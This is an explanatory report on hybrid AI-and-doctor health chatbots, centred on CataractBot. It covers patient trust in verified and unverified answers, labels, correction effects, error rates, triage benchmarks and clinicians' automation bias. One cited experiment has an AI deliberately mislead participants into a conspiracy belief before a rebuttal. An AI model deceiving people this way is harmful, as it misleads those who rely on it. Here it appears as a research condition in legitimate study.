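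In a verified-only design, the user would never see the "10 days", so the correction could not lower their opinion of the bot, but they would also never learn how often the bot's drafts need correcting. The hospital's reputation would depend more on how long people waited.

### What CataractBot's users said about trust

In the pilot interviews, people said they came to trust the answers because doctors and coordinators checked them. One attendant told Ramjee and colleagues that "the trust only came when I saw the green tick mark". But four participants said they trusted the bot's unverified answers less after an expert had corrected one, and one patient wondered, "Should I even trust the bot?"

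Six people said they trusted the bot because they trusted the hospital, where they had already chosen to have the operation. The WhatsApp account carried the hospital's name, and a coordinator had advised them to sign up. This trust does not depend on the bot's accuracy, and it makes unchecked answers more persuasive than the same words would be from an unknown chatbot.

This evidence comes from interviews with at most 31 families at one hospital. The counts of four and six include only people who raised the subject, and others might have agreed if the interviewer had asked them. Nobody rated their trust before and after a correction, so the size of the loss is unknown. The interviews also don't show whether corrections changed anyone's trust in their surgeon.

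An experiment in which an AI helped a human expert fix errors gives a hint. Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026) asked 166 people to imagine being the patient in a video of a technician scanning a leg for blood clots. In some videos the technician made two errors and fixed them with help from an AI or a reference book, and every scan ended successfully. When the researchers combined the results with those of an earlier experiment on academic advising, they found that errors lowered trust in the human expert but had no detectable effect on trust in the AI or in the human and AI as a team. If the same holds when a doctor corrects a bot, patients will lose trust in the bot but mostly keep their trust in the hospital's service. But the AI in these videos never made a mistake, and people may judge a machine's errors differently from a person's.

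### When it is good to trust the bot less

Trust is calibrated when it matches reliability, so people should trust unverified answers less if those answers are less reliable. Ramjee and colleagues, however, treat the loss of trust as a problem and suggest that a future version of the chatbot could solve it by showing only verified answers.

Suppose 85 of every 100 unverified answers are right, close to the share of medical answers that doctors rated accurate and complete in Sachdeva and colleagues' larger deployment. A patient who expects 99 to be right trusts the bot too much. If seeing a correction lowers that expectation to about 85, the patient benefits from trusting the bot less. If it lowers the expectation to 40, the patient will ignore a lot of good advice and probably go back to phoning the hospital. It is unclear from the four participants' remarks which of these happened to them.

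Most patients also see too few answers to judge the bot well. If a family gets six answers, each with an 85% chance of being right, there is a 38% chance that the doctor corrects none of them and a 22% chance that the doctor corrects two or more. Some families using the same bot would conclude that it is never wrong, and others that it is wrong at least a third of the time. The hospital could help by telling everyone at enrolment what share of answers doctors leave unchanged.

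Knowing a chatbot's average accuracy doesn't tell a patient which answers to doubt. Ideally, people would accept the right answers and reject the wrong ones. *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (2025) measured how well India's ASHAs could do this. On fairly clear-cut questions, they accepted 90.5% of the correct advice and followed only 9.1% of the wrong advice from a bot that presented itself as coming from the health department. Results were similar on more ambiguous questions. The ASHAs liked a bot that presented itself as a fellow ASHA more, but it encouraged them to accept answers uncritically. One ASHA said she already knew the right answer, but the official style made her slow down and compare.

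Most cataract patients have much less knowledge to check an answer against. They depend on the doctor's tick or correction to tell good answers from bad ones, and until it arrives they can only treat every answer with the same general caution.

CataractBot's marks may also make people more cautious than they need to be. An answer that leaves something out gets the same red cross as a false one, and omissions were much more common. Some of the people who lost trust may have seen a cross on an answer that was correct but incomplete. A separate mark meaning "the doctor has added something" would represent the bot's accuracy more fairly and be more useful to the patient.

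A chatbot can also protect users' trust by correcting itself. In *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust* (Sen and Lee, 2026), 120 people chatted with Drew, a friendly bot that made a false health claim, such as that spinach is an exceptionally good source of iron. Later in the session, either Drew, an "expert" chatbot called Dr. Kerry, or a web page corrected the claim. All three corrections reduced belief in the claim about equally. On a seven-point scale, people rated Drew's trustworthiness at 5.59 when Drew made the correction, 4.79 when Dr. Kerry did, and 4.76 when the web page did.

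CataractBot's designers could copy this by having the bot present the surgeon's correction as its own. But Drew made the same error in all three groups, so the extra trust did not reflect better answers. Some participants took self-correction as a sign that Drew learns from its mistakes. That would be partly true of CataractBot, which stores many corrections overnight, but a patient who hears "I was wrong" may not realise that only the surgeon noticed the mistake. Sen and Lee measured trust only at the end, so their experiment cannot show how much the error reduced it.

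### Labels that name an AI, a doctor or both

In *CataractBot*, the doctor's check seems to matter a great deal to users, but Reis, Reis and Kunde (2024) found that it made no difference in the two experiments reported in *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*. Participants all read the same four short exchanges, about quitting smoking, colonoscopy, agoraphobia and acid reflux. ChatGPT had drafted the replies and a physician had edited them. A third of the participants were told the replies came from a doctor, a third from an AI, and a third from an AI with a doctor's involvement.

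The first experiment had 1,050 participants from many countries, and the second had 1,230 who were representative of the British population. In both, people rated the replies as more reliable and empathetic when the label named only a doctor. Adding a doctor to the AI label did not raise the ratings, even though the second experiment described that advice as "revised and supplemented by a licensed medical doctor". People were also less willing to follow advice with either AI label than advice attributed only to a doctor.

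These effects were small. In the first experiment, if one person from the doctor group and one from the AI group rated the reliability of the same reply, the person in the doctor group would give the higher rating about 58% of the time. The labels did not affect how many people saved a link to the service that had supposedly written the replies. Chatbots have become much more familiar since then, so the public may react differently now.

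The results may differ from the Sankara interviews because each participant in Reis and colleagues' experiments saw only one label. Someone who reads "AI, revised by a doctor" may notice only the word "AI". CataractBot's users saw the question mark on an answer change to a tick, which draws attention to what the doctor did. That doctor was usually their own surgeon, whereas the doctor in the experiments was unnamed.

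*Patient Perceptions on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Creating Clinical Research* supports this explanation, because human review made a large difference to trust when people could compare it with no review. About 43% of the 1,010 survey respondents said they would have "some" or "a lot of" trust in a clinical trial document that AI wrote alone, compared with 75% if a human reviewed it and 86% if only humans wrote it. However, trial documents are not personal medical advice, and it is easy to favour human review in a survey when it doesn't involve waiting longer.

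Health systems that use AI to draft portal messages must decide what to tell patients when a clinician has approved the draft. *Ethics in Patient Preferences for Artificial Intelligence–Drafted Responses to Electronic Messages* (Cavalier, Goldstein and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 1,455 members of a patient advisory committee at Duke University's health system in late 2023. The members read replies to three invented messages, about a prescription refill, a side effect and a possible cancer on a scan. Doctors wrote some of the replies and ChatGPT wrote the others. The researchers varied the stated author separately from the real one, so a doctor's reply might appear with an AI label.

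People preferred the AI's replies by 0.30 points on a five-point satisfaction scale, perhaps because they were longer and more detailed. But satisfaction was 0.13 points lower when replies were labelled as an AI's than when they were labelled as a human's. The label's effect was no larger for the possible cancer than for the refill. Sun, Ma and colleagues (2025) found the same pattern in a survey of 142 people, who trusted health information more when an AI had written it and also when it was labelled as human-written.

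Cavalier and colleagues found no significant difference in satisfaction between naming a human author and naming nobody, which suggests that people assume a human wrote the message unless told otherwise. A verified-only service that omits the AI label would therefore gain a little satisfaction, but patients would be mistaken about who wrote the message. When people ranked five ways of disclosing AI, they most preferred the statement that Dr. T. wrote the message "with the support of automated tools". That wording is fair if Dr. T. rewrote the AI's draft, but misleading if Dr. T. only clicked to approve it. Since satisfaction was still 78% with an AI label, compared with 82% with a human one, hospitals would lose little satisfaction by stating precisely how the message was written.

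Disclosing AI use may affect trust in the doctor as well as in the message. In *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence*, 1,276 adults rated a fictional physician as less competent, trustworthy and empathetic if the description mentioned AI, even when the physician used it only for administration. They were also less willing to make an appointment. But many of the people interviewed for *Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI)–Assisted Self-Diagnosis and the Patient-Physician Relationship* trusted their doctor more when an AI they had consulted reached the same conclusion. One patient, who feared that a virus was causing their stomach pain, accepted the doctor's explanation about diet more readily because the AI had also attributed the pain to diet. A green tick in a hybrid design shows patients this kind of agreement, while a verified-only design hides both agreement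 and disagreement.

### Whether the doctor decides before seeing the AI's answer

Patients may also care whether the doctor formed an opinion before seeing the AI's. *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust* (Schaffernak, Cecil and colleagues, 2026) tested this in Germany with written descriptions of four eye consultations, including a glaucoma check and an emergency with a detached retina. In the first experiment, 489 people imagined being the patient. On a seven-point scale, their trust in the doctor's decisions averaged 5.28 without AI, 5.37 when AI only highlighted features in the images, and 5.00 when it also suggested a diagnosis.

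The second experiment, with 570 people, also varied when the doctor looked at the AI's output. The table shows average trust in the medical decisions, which was 5.17 without AI.

| When the doctor saw the AI's output | AI highlighted features | AI suggested a diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Together with the images | 5.51 | 4.87 |
| After making an independent assessment | 5.54 | 5.35 |

An AI's suggested diagnosis lowered trust only when the doctor saw it before forming an opinion. In their comments, participants worried that a wrong suggestion might sway the doctor, and several wanted the doctor to state a diagnosis before consulting the AI for a second opinion.

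CataractBot's doctors see the bot's answer along with the question, which is the order these participants liked least. A verified-only version would normally work the same way. Patients who trust the green tick may therefore think the check is more independent than it is. It is unclear whether doctors do rely too much on the AI's answer, but a hospital could address the concern by hiding that answer until the doctor has typed a few words. This would take only seconds for a question about hair washing, where the doctor could type "2 w", but for longer answers the hospital would lose much of the time that the AI saves.

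Schaffernak and colleagues' participants were about 25 years old on average and had no eye disease, so cataract patients might respond differently. Lower trust also did not necessarily make people disregard the doctor's advice. In the second experiment, willingness to follow it was 5.38 when the doctor saw the AI's diagnosis straight away and 5.54 without AI, but the difference was not significant.

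### Whether a correction undoes the first answer

A patient can trust the doctor's correction completely and still be influenced by the answer it replaced. Psychologists call this the continued influence effect. In a typical experiment, people read that carelessly stored flammable liquids caused a warehouse fire, and later read that they did not. When asked about the explosions, many still mention the liquids. *Does explaining the origins of misinformation improve the effectiveness of a given correction?* reports that a retraction usually makes people rely less on the false information, but they often still rely on it more than people who never read it. *Comparing the use of open and closed questions for Web-based measures of the continued-influence effect* notes that the effect can persist even in people who remember the correction.

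This favours the verified-only design, because an answer cannot influence patients who never saw it. For example, the attendant alarmed by the bot's answer about coughing might have stayed a little anxious even after the doctor corrected it.

However, thorough corrections can work very well. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) describes an experiment in which an AI first argued for a conspiracy theory. Participants then learned that it had misled them and read a rebuttal of each false claim. Their belief fell 19.2 points, to below its level before the conversation. A doctor who types "2 w" between operations gives a much less thorough correction, and the polite sentence the model writes from it might not explain why the first answer was wrong. A patient may not need an explanation to remember a new number of days, but it could help someone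 the first answer frightened.

Corrections also tend to work better when they replace the false information with something else. A correction such as "two weeks" gives users a replacement, while a red cross alone only marks the answer as wrong. Users whose promised correction never came knew that something was wrong but not what to believe instead.

A warning works best if people see it before the information. *The continued influence effect and situation models* (Hey, Schaper and Bayen, 2026) describes an experiment in which 435 people read a news report about a waterworks that shut down after fish died. The report blamed a company's toxic chemicals and later withdrew the accusation. Each statement came from either a reputable journalist or a less credible blogger, and participants learned which before or after reading it. The source's credibility affected their later judgements only if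 they knew it beforehand. They seem to have formed their understanding of the event as they read, and did not revise it when they learned the source afterwards.

CataractBot's question mark is a small WhatsApp reaction icon attached to the message, so a patient may well read the whole answer before noticing it. A sentence at the top, such as "No doctor has checked this yet", would probably work better. *Vaccination against misinformation* also found that preparing people in advance reduces the continued influence effect, so coordinators could show new users an example of a corrected answer when they enrol. For the same reason, a correction should name the surgeon before giving the new advice.

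*Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice* found that people considered advice more credible when it was attributed to a nurse rather than an AI, but it mattered more whether the advice matched their intuition. A patient may therefore follow a plausible unverified answer despite a well-placed warning, and resist a doctor's correction that seems odd.

### Whether patients notice and understand the marks

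Ramjee and colleagues worried that the icons might be too complex, but participants called them self-explanatory. One attendant said his father understood the tick without his help. The researcher had explained the icons at enrolment, though, so this does not show that a new user would understand them unaided.

People noticed the green tick mainly because a notification came with it, and the researchers considered the tick easy to miss on its own. The question mark is just as small and has no notification. Missing it is also more dangerous, because the reader may think a doctor has approved the answer, while missing a tick only makes the reader too cautious.

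The WhatsApp account itself may also have confused users. WhatsApp showed a green tick beside the hospital's name to confirm that the account was genuine, so users could see a green "verified" mark even when the latest answer was unverified. Users who think a doctor is typing are also unlikely to understand that a question mark means an answer is unverified. Eighteen people addressed the bot as "Doctor", "Sir" or "Ma'am". Many were probably just being polite, but two patients with limited literacy treated the chat as a conversation with a person, and one of them told it when the family would leave home for the hospital.

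Icons work especially poorly for people who listen to the bot's recorded replies, mostly older patients who have trouble reading. Patients sent 18 of their 26 voice questions after surgery, when their vision was often still poor and staff had advised them to limit screen time. The recording should therefore begin by saying whether a doctor has checked the answer.

Some participants also shared the bot's answers with other people who were having cataract surgery. A reaction icon belongs to the original message, so a forwarded copy would presumably arrive without its question mark, and the recipient would not see a later correction. Putting the warning in the text would keep it in forwarded copies, but recipients would still miss corrections. The hospital could test whether any of these marks work by asking a sample of users, just after an answer arrives, whether a doctor has checked it yet.

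## How often immediate answers are wrong, and when that is dangerous

How much patients should trust an unverified answer depends on how often such answers are wrong and how harmful the errors can be. Nearly all the evidence from Sankara comes from the buttons staff pressed to answer the question "Is the answer accurate and complete?" Doctors approved 69.8% of medical answers in the pilot (Ramjee and colleagues) and 84.5% in the 24-week deployment (Sachdeva and colleagues).

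Doctors judged whether each answer was both accurate and complete, so a true answer that left out a useful detail could get a "No", and so could an "I don't know". The share of false answers may therefore be lower than 30% or 15%. Doctors also had no button to record whether a bad answer only lacked detail or could have led to someone losing their sight.

### What staff at Sankara rejected

The deployment's counts show what became of the 1,797 answers that the bot sent for checking.

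| What staff did | Answers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted the answer | 1,347 | 75% |
| Rejected an "I don't know" reply | 145 | 8% |
| Rejected a real answer | 174 | 10% |
| Never responded | 131 | 7% |

Sachdeva and colleagues give the share accepted as 76%, but it is 75% by their counts. The 84.5% for medical answers is higher because it excludes both the answers nobody checked and the logistical answers, of which staff approved only 69.5%.

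A doctor or coordinator rejected 174 real answers after the bot had sent them to patients. These were about 10% of everything the bot sent and about 12% of the real answers that somebody checked.

Few of those 174 answers seem to have contained a false statement. Sachdeva and colleagues classify 7.8% of medical corrections and 2.1% of logistical ones as factual, but it is unclear what totals these percentages are based on. They can't be exact shares of the 187 medical and 114 logistical corrections reported elsewhere in the paper, because no whole number of corrections gives either figure. They match 16 out of 205 and 5 out of 243, though the paper doesn't explain those totals. If those counts are right, staff corrected 21 factual errors in the 1,666 answers they judged, or 1.3%. Applying the percentages to the reported corrections instead gives about 17 errors, or 1%.

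Even some of these were matters of opinion. When someone asked whether the patient could eat oily food, the bot suggested keeping to the usual diet after surgery. A doctor changed the answer to advise against oily food, which can cause coughing and strain the eye, but another surgeon might have left it unchanged.

Additions were much more common than factual corrections. About half answered questions to which the bot had replied "I don't know", and the other half added detail to an answer the bot had given. Hallucinations were even rarer than corrections, with five in nearly 2,000 messages.

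Approval of all answers, medical and logistical, rose from 65.6% in the first four weeks to 84.6% in the last four. "I don't know" replies became about 8 percentage points less common, which could explain up to two-fifths of the 19-point gain. The rest probably came from better answers as the knowledge base grew, though the doctors may also have become less strict. Either way, the first patients faced the biggest risk from unverified answers. A hospital starting a similar service could hold every answer for approval in the first month or two, then switch to the hybrid design once approval levels off.

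None of this establishes how often an unverified answer could have caused serious harm. Even if none of the 1,260 medical answers that doctors judged was dangerous, the true rate could still be as high as about one in 420, the usual 95% upper limit for a sample of that size with no cases. At that rate, the 10,000 questions that Ho and Jain later reported would have produced about 24 dangerous answers. The counts also leave out any errors that the checking doctor missed.

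### What current models leave out

CataractBot used GPT-4 to answer mostly simple questions from the hospital's own documents. Newer models are much stronger, but the best recent test of their safety, *First, do NOHARM* (2025), also uses much harder questions. Its latest version, from mid-2026, starts with 100 cases in which a primary care doctor wrote to a specialist for advice, and adds 10 slightly altered versions of each. For every case, three physicians rated about 42 possible actions, such as ordering a test or starting a drug, from 1 (clearly inappropriate) to 9 (clearly appropriate). A model makes an error by recommending a bad action or leaving out a good one. An error counts as severe only if all three physicians put the possible harm in the top category.

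The researchers tested 20 general models and 4 AI tools for clinicians that search medical sources. Depending on the system, following its advice could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions. According to Fortune (2026), the tests included GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 by July 2026, but Doximity Ask, a tool for doctors, scored highest. The head of its competitor OpenEvidence disputes that result and objects to retests. The makers of one product asked for a retest because they had been updating it during the first test, and the paper gives both scores.

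These percentages aren't comparable with CataractBot's because a specialist consultation calls for a full plan, while a patient's question about tea before surgery needs only a one-sentence answer. The automated grader was also strict, often counting an action as missing if the model had only implied it. The researchers say the rates apply to this set of cases and don't estimate how often patients are harmed.

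The emphasis on omissions does carry over to chatbots for patients. Someone who reads a false statement might notice that it contradicts the discharge leaflet, but nothing in an incomplete answer shows what is missing. An answer about eye drops can be accurate but leave out that sudden pain means going back to the hospital. Omissions also vary between topics in ways that are hard to predict. *IatroBench* (2026) scores the harm from a model's omissions on a scale from 0 to 4. GPT-5.2 scored 0 on several scenarios in the "golden hour" category, but 4 on one harm reduction scenario, where five other models scored 1 or 2.

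*First, do NOHARM* also found that recommending nothing could have caused severe harm in 37% of cases, which is worse than any model tested. This comparison favours answering at once, because a patient without an answer may well do nothing, but it is more relevant to messages that nobody ever answers than to delayed replies. The test treats doing nothing as permanent, while a patient at Sankara would usually have waited a few hours. Going without a blood test for that long seldom hurts anyone.

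A second model can remove some errors before the patient sees them. In the same study, having one model review another's advice reduced potential harm when the final reviewer was a strong model, and it worked better on average when the models came from different companies. A hybrid chatbot could run this check in seconds, although both models can miss the same error.

### How soon the patient needs care

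Current models still have trouble with triage, or deciding how urgently someone needs care. *PatientAgentBench* (2026) had two AI judges score 1,200 conversations for each of 10 models. The best four, which included Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, came close to full marks on most measures but handled triage adequately in only 76% to 88% of conversations. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), chatbots underestimated the urgency of 5.5% of psychiatric emergencies, each time recommending an assessment within 24 to 48 hours. That is far better than telling the person to rest at home, but waiting up to two days could still be dangerous.

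The finding that ChatGPT Health's advice was not urgent enough in 52% of emergencies comes from only four written cases, two of asthma and two of diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood), each in 16 variants. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) gave the basic version of those cases to six leading models. When the models had to choose one of four letters, as in the original test, 17% of their answers were not urgent enough. When they replied in ordinary prose to a message written the way a patient might write it, 50% were not urgent enough.

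However, every failed prose answer told the patient to get care the same day. The graders had to fit this into a scale that offered "emergency department now" or "within 24–48 hours", and they chose the second. A patient who followed such an answer might have been fine. About 60% of the prose answers also made the advice depend on the patient checking or reporting something, such as a reading or another symptom. This is sensible in a conversation, but it works only if the patient does the check and the chatbot can use the result. CataractBot could not follow a conversation well enough to use it.

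### When real people ask the questions

Most of these tests give the model a well-written case, but patients rarely write one. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) asked 1,298 people in Britain to imagine having one of ten medical problems at home. Participants had to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and decide what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some had help from GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, and a control group used whatever they normally would, mostly web searches and their own knowledge.

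When given the full scenario, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right course of action 56.3% of the time. People using the same models did so less than 34.5% and less than 44.2% of the time, respectively. They were no better than the control group at choosing what to do, and worse at naming a condition.

In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the participant's first message left out facts the model needed. The models' replies still included a relevant condition in roughly two-thirds of all conversations, but many participants didn't include it in their final answer. Two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, but one received advice to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

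The three models are now old, and the participants had less reason to persist because they weren't ill. Newer models ask better follow-up questions and should lose less information. But the results still suggest that a hospital should not estimate its chatbot's accuracy from exam-style tests, even if the model is very strong.

Real conversations also contain many unsafe answers. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026), in *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?*, collected the ChatGPT histories of 1,252 volunteers in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan and found 15,555 conversations about health. They had Gemini 3.1 Pro rate each reply for safety from 1 to 7, and counted scores of 3 or lower as unsafe. In India, 21.5% of health conversations contained at least one unsafe reply, compared with 20.6% to 26.3% in the other countries. For example, ChatGPT advised one parent against tuberculosis screening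 for a baby exposed to the disease.

How often replies were unsafe depended much more on the kind of question than on the user's age or sex. Between 8% and 12% of conversations seeking general health information had an unsafe reply, compared with 33% to 40% of those about symptoms and 40% to 48% of those about managing a condition. CataractBot's questions include general ones, such as "What kind of light meal is recommended before surgery?", and ones about symptoms, such as swelling after the operation.

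The researchers also re-rated 5,657 conversations after giving Gemini a summary of what the user had told ChatGPT earlier, such as a chronic illness. About a quarter of the conversations that had looked safe now had an unsafe reply. Ratings of fitness advice changed the most, because exercise or fasting that suits a healthy adult can hurt someone with an ulcer or a recent operation. CataractBot, which cannot see medical records, can make the same kind of mistake.

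In this study, the share of ChatGPT conversations rated unsafe rose from GPT-3.5 through GPT-5.1 in all four countries, then fell with GPT-5.2 in India and Nigeria. Part of the rise may come from the scoring, since each conversation got the score of its worst reply and people may have longer conversations with better models. Newer models may also attempt questions that older ones refused. An AI judge gave the ratings, and nobody knows how many users followed the advice or came to harm.

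### What makes a question high-risk

A high-risk question usually has some combination of four features: the possible harm is severe; the harm is irreversible, so a later correction can't undo it; the patient has to act before a doctor is likely to reply; and the right answer depends on the patient's record, which makes a general answer more likely to be wrong. Three questions show how these features combine.

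| | Washing hair after cataract surgery | Taking a blood thinner before surgery | Fever during chemotherapy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious result of a wrong answer | Eye infection, rarely | Stroke or bleeding | Death from infection |
| Whether a correction still helps | Yes, until the patient washes | No, if the harm has already happened | Only if it comes very soon |
| Time before the patient must act | Days | Days or hours | None |
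| Dependence on the record | Slight | Heavy | Mainly on knowing about the chemotherapy |

The hair-washing question suits an immediate answer, but the blood-thinner question is harder because both "yes" and "no" can be dangerous. Someone who takes the drug to protect a mechanical heart valve could have a stroke after stopping it, while someone who continues may bleed during the operation. The right advice depends on the drug, the reason for taking it and the type of anaesthetic, so a general document isn't enough to answer the question. If the patient asks a week before surgery, the chatbot should hold its answer until the surgeon has approved it, since there is plenty of time. If the patient asks at 10 pm the night before, the approved answer may come too late. The chatbot should then give the number of a doctor on call rather than guess or leave the patient waiting.

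Even a low-risk operation like cataract surgery can therefore produce high-risk questions, though probably not many. About 7% of messages in the 24-week deployment were questions about medication, roughly 150 in all, or less than one a day. Many were presumably harmless questions about eye drops. Sankara could have had a doctor approve every answer about medication before release with little extra work, if one was available to do it quickly.

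Wrong and delayed answers are both dangerous when a patient has a fever during chemotherapy, because the treatment can leave them with too few white blood cells to fight an infection. The patient could die if told to rest and take paracetamol, or if told only that a doctor will reply later. A prewritten instruction to get urgent care avoids both dangers and can be nearly the same for everyone.

The chatbot still has to recognise when to send it. A patient might write only "I have a temperature, what can I take?" and not mention chemotherapy, because everyone at the clinic already knows about it. The hospital therefore needs to give a cancer chatbot at least a record of which patients are having chemotherapy. Without that record, the chatbot should treat every fever as urgent and accept the false alarms.

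### Messages from cancer patients

Ramjee and colleagues suggested that cancer treatment might call for verified-only answers, and two studies of GPT-4 help to test this. In 2023, six radiation oncologists in Boston read GPT-4's draft replies to 100 invented messages from cancer patients. Chen, Guevara and colleagues (2024), in *The effect of using a large language model*, report that in 11 of 156 assessments (7.1%) the oncologist thought the draft risked severe harm if sent unedited, and in one more the oncologist saw a risk of death. Most of the harmful drafts were wrong about how urgent the problem was. The drafts were also about five times as long as the oncologists' own replies but less likely to include advice to come in, an omission that is particularly dangerous because a long, informative message looks thorough.

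A larger study used real messages and found much less danger. In *Application of AI Chatbot in Responding to Asynchronous Text-Based Messages*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4 on 4,257 messages that patients had sent to 17 oncologists in China. Three other oncologists then judged unlabeled answers from the chatbot and the original doctors. The researchers separated patient education, such as explaining a test result, from medical decisions, such as choosing a treatment.

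| | GPT-4 | Oncologists |
|---|---|---|
| Education: answers with an error | 7.6% | 4.9% |
| Education: answers that could cause harm | 4.9% | 3.6% |
| Decisions: answers with an error | 3.1% | 2.0% |
| Decisions: answers that could cause harm | 2.9% | 1.5% |

Bai and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 is comparable to doctors at education but unreliable for decisions. Their counts don't fully support this. GPT-4 gave potentially harmful answers more often in education than in decisions. They also report no significant difference in accuracy for education, although a gap of 180 errors to 117 on the same 2,364 messages would be very unlikely by chance. For both education and decisions, having an oncologist answer instead of GPT-4 would have avoided about 13 or 14 potentially harmful answers per 1,000 messages. Answers that could cause significant harm were rare, with five from GPT-4 and seven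 from the oncologists.

This comparison may be slightly unfair to the chatbot, because the researchers removed its recommendations to seek professional advice before the judges saw the answers. Such a recommendation can make a wrong answer fairly safe if the patient follows it. But several of GPT-4's errors should worry a cancer service. For example, when a patient with a history of breast cancer reported persistent back pain, the chatbot attributed the pain to the muscles and joints, whereas an oncologist would have considered whether the cancer had spread to the bones.

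Bai and colleagues think missing history caused some of the errors. Established patients often didn't mention their treatment because their own doctor already knew about it. If a patient on chemotherapy asked about nausea, that doctor would think of the chemotherapy, while the chatbot might only suggest a change of diet. A newer model would have more medical knowledge but would still lack the patient's history unless it requested it or could read the record. Having a doctor approve the answer first helps with this only if that doctor knows the patient or opens the file.

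There is also some evidence that cancer patients care more about a doctor's answer when a decision is at stake. A panel of 20 patients rated the same answers from oncologists and GPT-4 without knowing who had written them. They trusted both about equally for education, but for decisions they found 93% of the oncologists' answers at least moderately trustworthy, compared with only 51% of GPT-4's. They weren't choosing between a quick answer and a slow one, so this doesn't show how long they would wait for a doctor's answer.

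In cancer care, the argument for verified-only answers is strongest for treatment decisions, because there is often time to wait. *First, do NOHARM* includes the case of a woman with advanced melanoma who had a severe reaction to an immunotherapy infusion and wanted to continue the treatment. GPT-5.5's answer was to stop the next dose and consult her oncologist, but the older Gemini 2.5 Pro's was to go ahead cautiously with extra medication. Her next dose was two weeks away, so waiting a day for the oncologist would have done her almost no harm, while the wrong answer could have killed her.

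The same rule would work badly for a fever, which needs an immediate instruction, and would do little for someone asking what a biopsy is. Many of OncoBot's users probably ask when to stop eating before their operation, as cataract patients do. A cancer diagnosis alone is a poor reason to make them wait for that answer.

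## Whether clinicians catch the errors

An oncologist's review protects the patient only if the oncologist notices the errors in the chatbot's answer, whether the review happens before or after the patient sees it. If the doctor misses an error and taps "Yes", the patient may be worse off than without the review, because a doctor has vouched for a wrong answer.

### How staff at Sankara checked the answers

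One doctor in the CataractBot pilot estimated that a check took 15 to 20 seconds, and later data from the same hospital group support this. In *Editing with AI*, nine cataract surgeons answered 144 common patient questions, some from scratch and some by revising a GPT-4o draft. The surgeons spent about 21 seconds, on average, on a draft they left unchanged. The drafts were roughly 60 words long, so the surgeons had enough time to read one and think about it briefly, but not to look anything up.

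Sachdeva and colleagues report that staff in the larger deployment ignored about 25% of logistical questions (roughly 133) and 1.3% of medical ones (roughly 16). These counts include 18 answers that staff rejected but never corrected. Coordinators were rushed, and they had little to gain from answering because a reply about one patient's appointment could not go into the knowledge base and save them work later. A nurse interviewed for *Integrating Large Language Models Into Patient Health Education* described the same weakness in checking answers after patients receive them, since nobody corrects a wrong answer in time if nurses forget.

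Clinicians can also miss errors in answers they read carefully. The senior surgeon who approved the phone number with an extra digit read closely enough to reword about half of the corrections in the pilot before storing them, mostly to improve tone and structure. But nobody can tell that a phone number is wrong from the sentence around it, so the surgeon would have had to compare it with the real number. The same is true of many doses and dates.

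In CataractBot, doctors never see the answer that GPT-4 writes from their correction. Ramjee and colleagues chose this to save doctors work. A later audit of 60 merged corrections found no failures, but the true failure rate could still be up to about 5%. In *Editing with AI*, surgeons could tell GPT-4o how to change a draft, and it got at least five of 134 instructions wrong, in one case deleting the second sentence instead of the third. If CataractBot failed that often, an audit of 60 would still find no failures about one time in ten.

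Deleting the right sentence may be harder for a model than turning "2 w" into "two weeks", and newer models presumably do both better. But the surgeons noticed these mistakes because the screen highlighted every change. CataractBot could send doctors the merged answer with the same highlighting and ask them to reply only if something is wrong.

### When doctors disagree with one another

Some corrections at Sankara replaced one doctor's opinion with another's. Once the knowledge base held both "10 days" and "two weeks" as the wait before washing hair, doctors kept correcting whichever answer they disagreed with. More than half of medical questions went to a second doctor, so the advice that got the green tick depended partly on which doctor checked their phone first.

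*Editing with AI* describes a draft that told patients to wait one week before washing their hair. A surgeon who would have said two weeks left it unchanged because it was "not completely wrong". A tick can therefore mean that the clinician would give the same advice or only that they find it acceptable, and the patient cannot tell which.

One surgeon in that study said a hospital would want a single standard on matters such as when patients should return after surgery. If the surgeons agreed on the timing in advance, they would waste less time overruling one another, and a rejected answer would be a clearer sign of a real mistake. Another surgeon preferred to tailor advice, because a rural patient who asks about swimming may swim in a well and a city patient in a pool. The bot could handle this by asking where the patient swims.

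### Experiments with wrong AI advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without enough scrutiny. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes how people using older automated systems act on incorrect advice and overlook problems that the system fails to flag. Similarly, a doctor checking a chatbot could approve a wrong dose, or approve advice about eye drops that leaves out the warning signs.

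Biro and colleagues (2025) asked 20 primary care physicians to work through 18 patient messages in a simulated portal. Each message came with an AI draft, and four of the drafts contained planted errors. Medical Economics reports that most of the physicians missed critical mistakes. On average they missed about two-thirds of the errors, and only one physician addressed all four. The physicians sent between 35% and 45% of the faulty drafts without edits. The study was small, and the physicians may have been less careful than usual because no real patients were involved.

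A run of correct suggestions may make people especially easy to mislead. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with what they believed was a new AI product. To establish its credibility, its first 10 suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the share fell from 82% to 46%. Long experience probably helps protect patients from these errors, but not nearly enough.

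AI advice can still improve doctors' work overall. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered 71% of questions correctly alone and 83% with a language model's help. But when a physician had been right and the model was wrong, the physician switched to the wrong answer about a third of the time. Harmful answers were also less common with AI help in *Editing with AI*, where other surgeons rated 7 of the 144 answers that started from an editable draft as harmful, compared with 14 of the 144 written from scratch. The answers written from scratch were much shorter and left more out. So a hospital that took the drafts away to avoid automation bias would not necessarily make patients safer.

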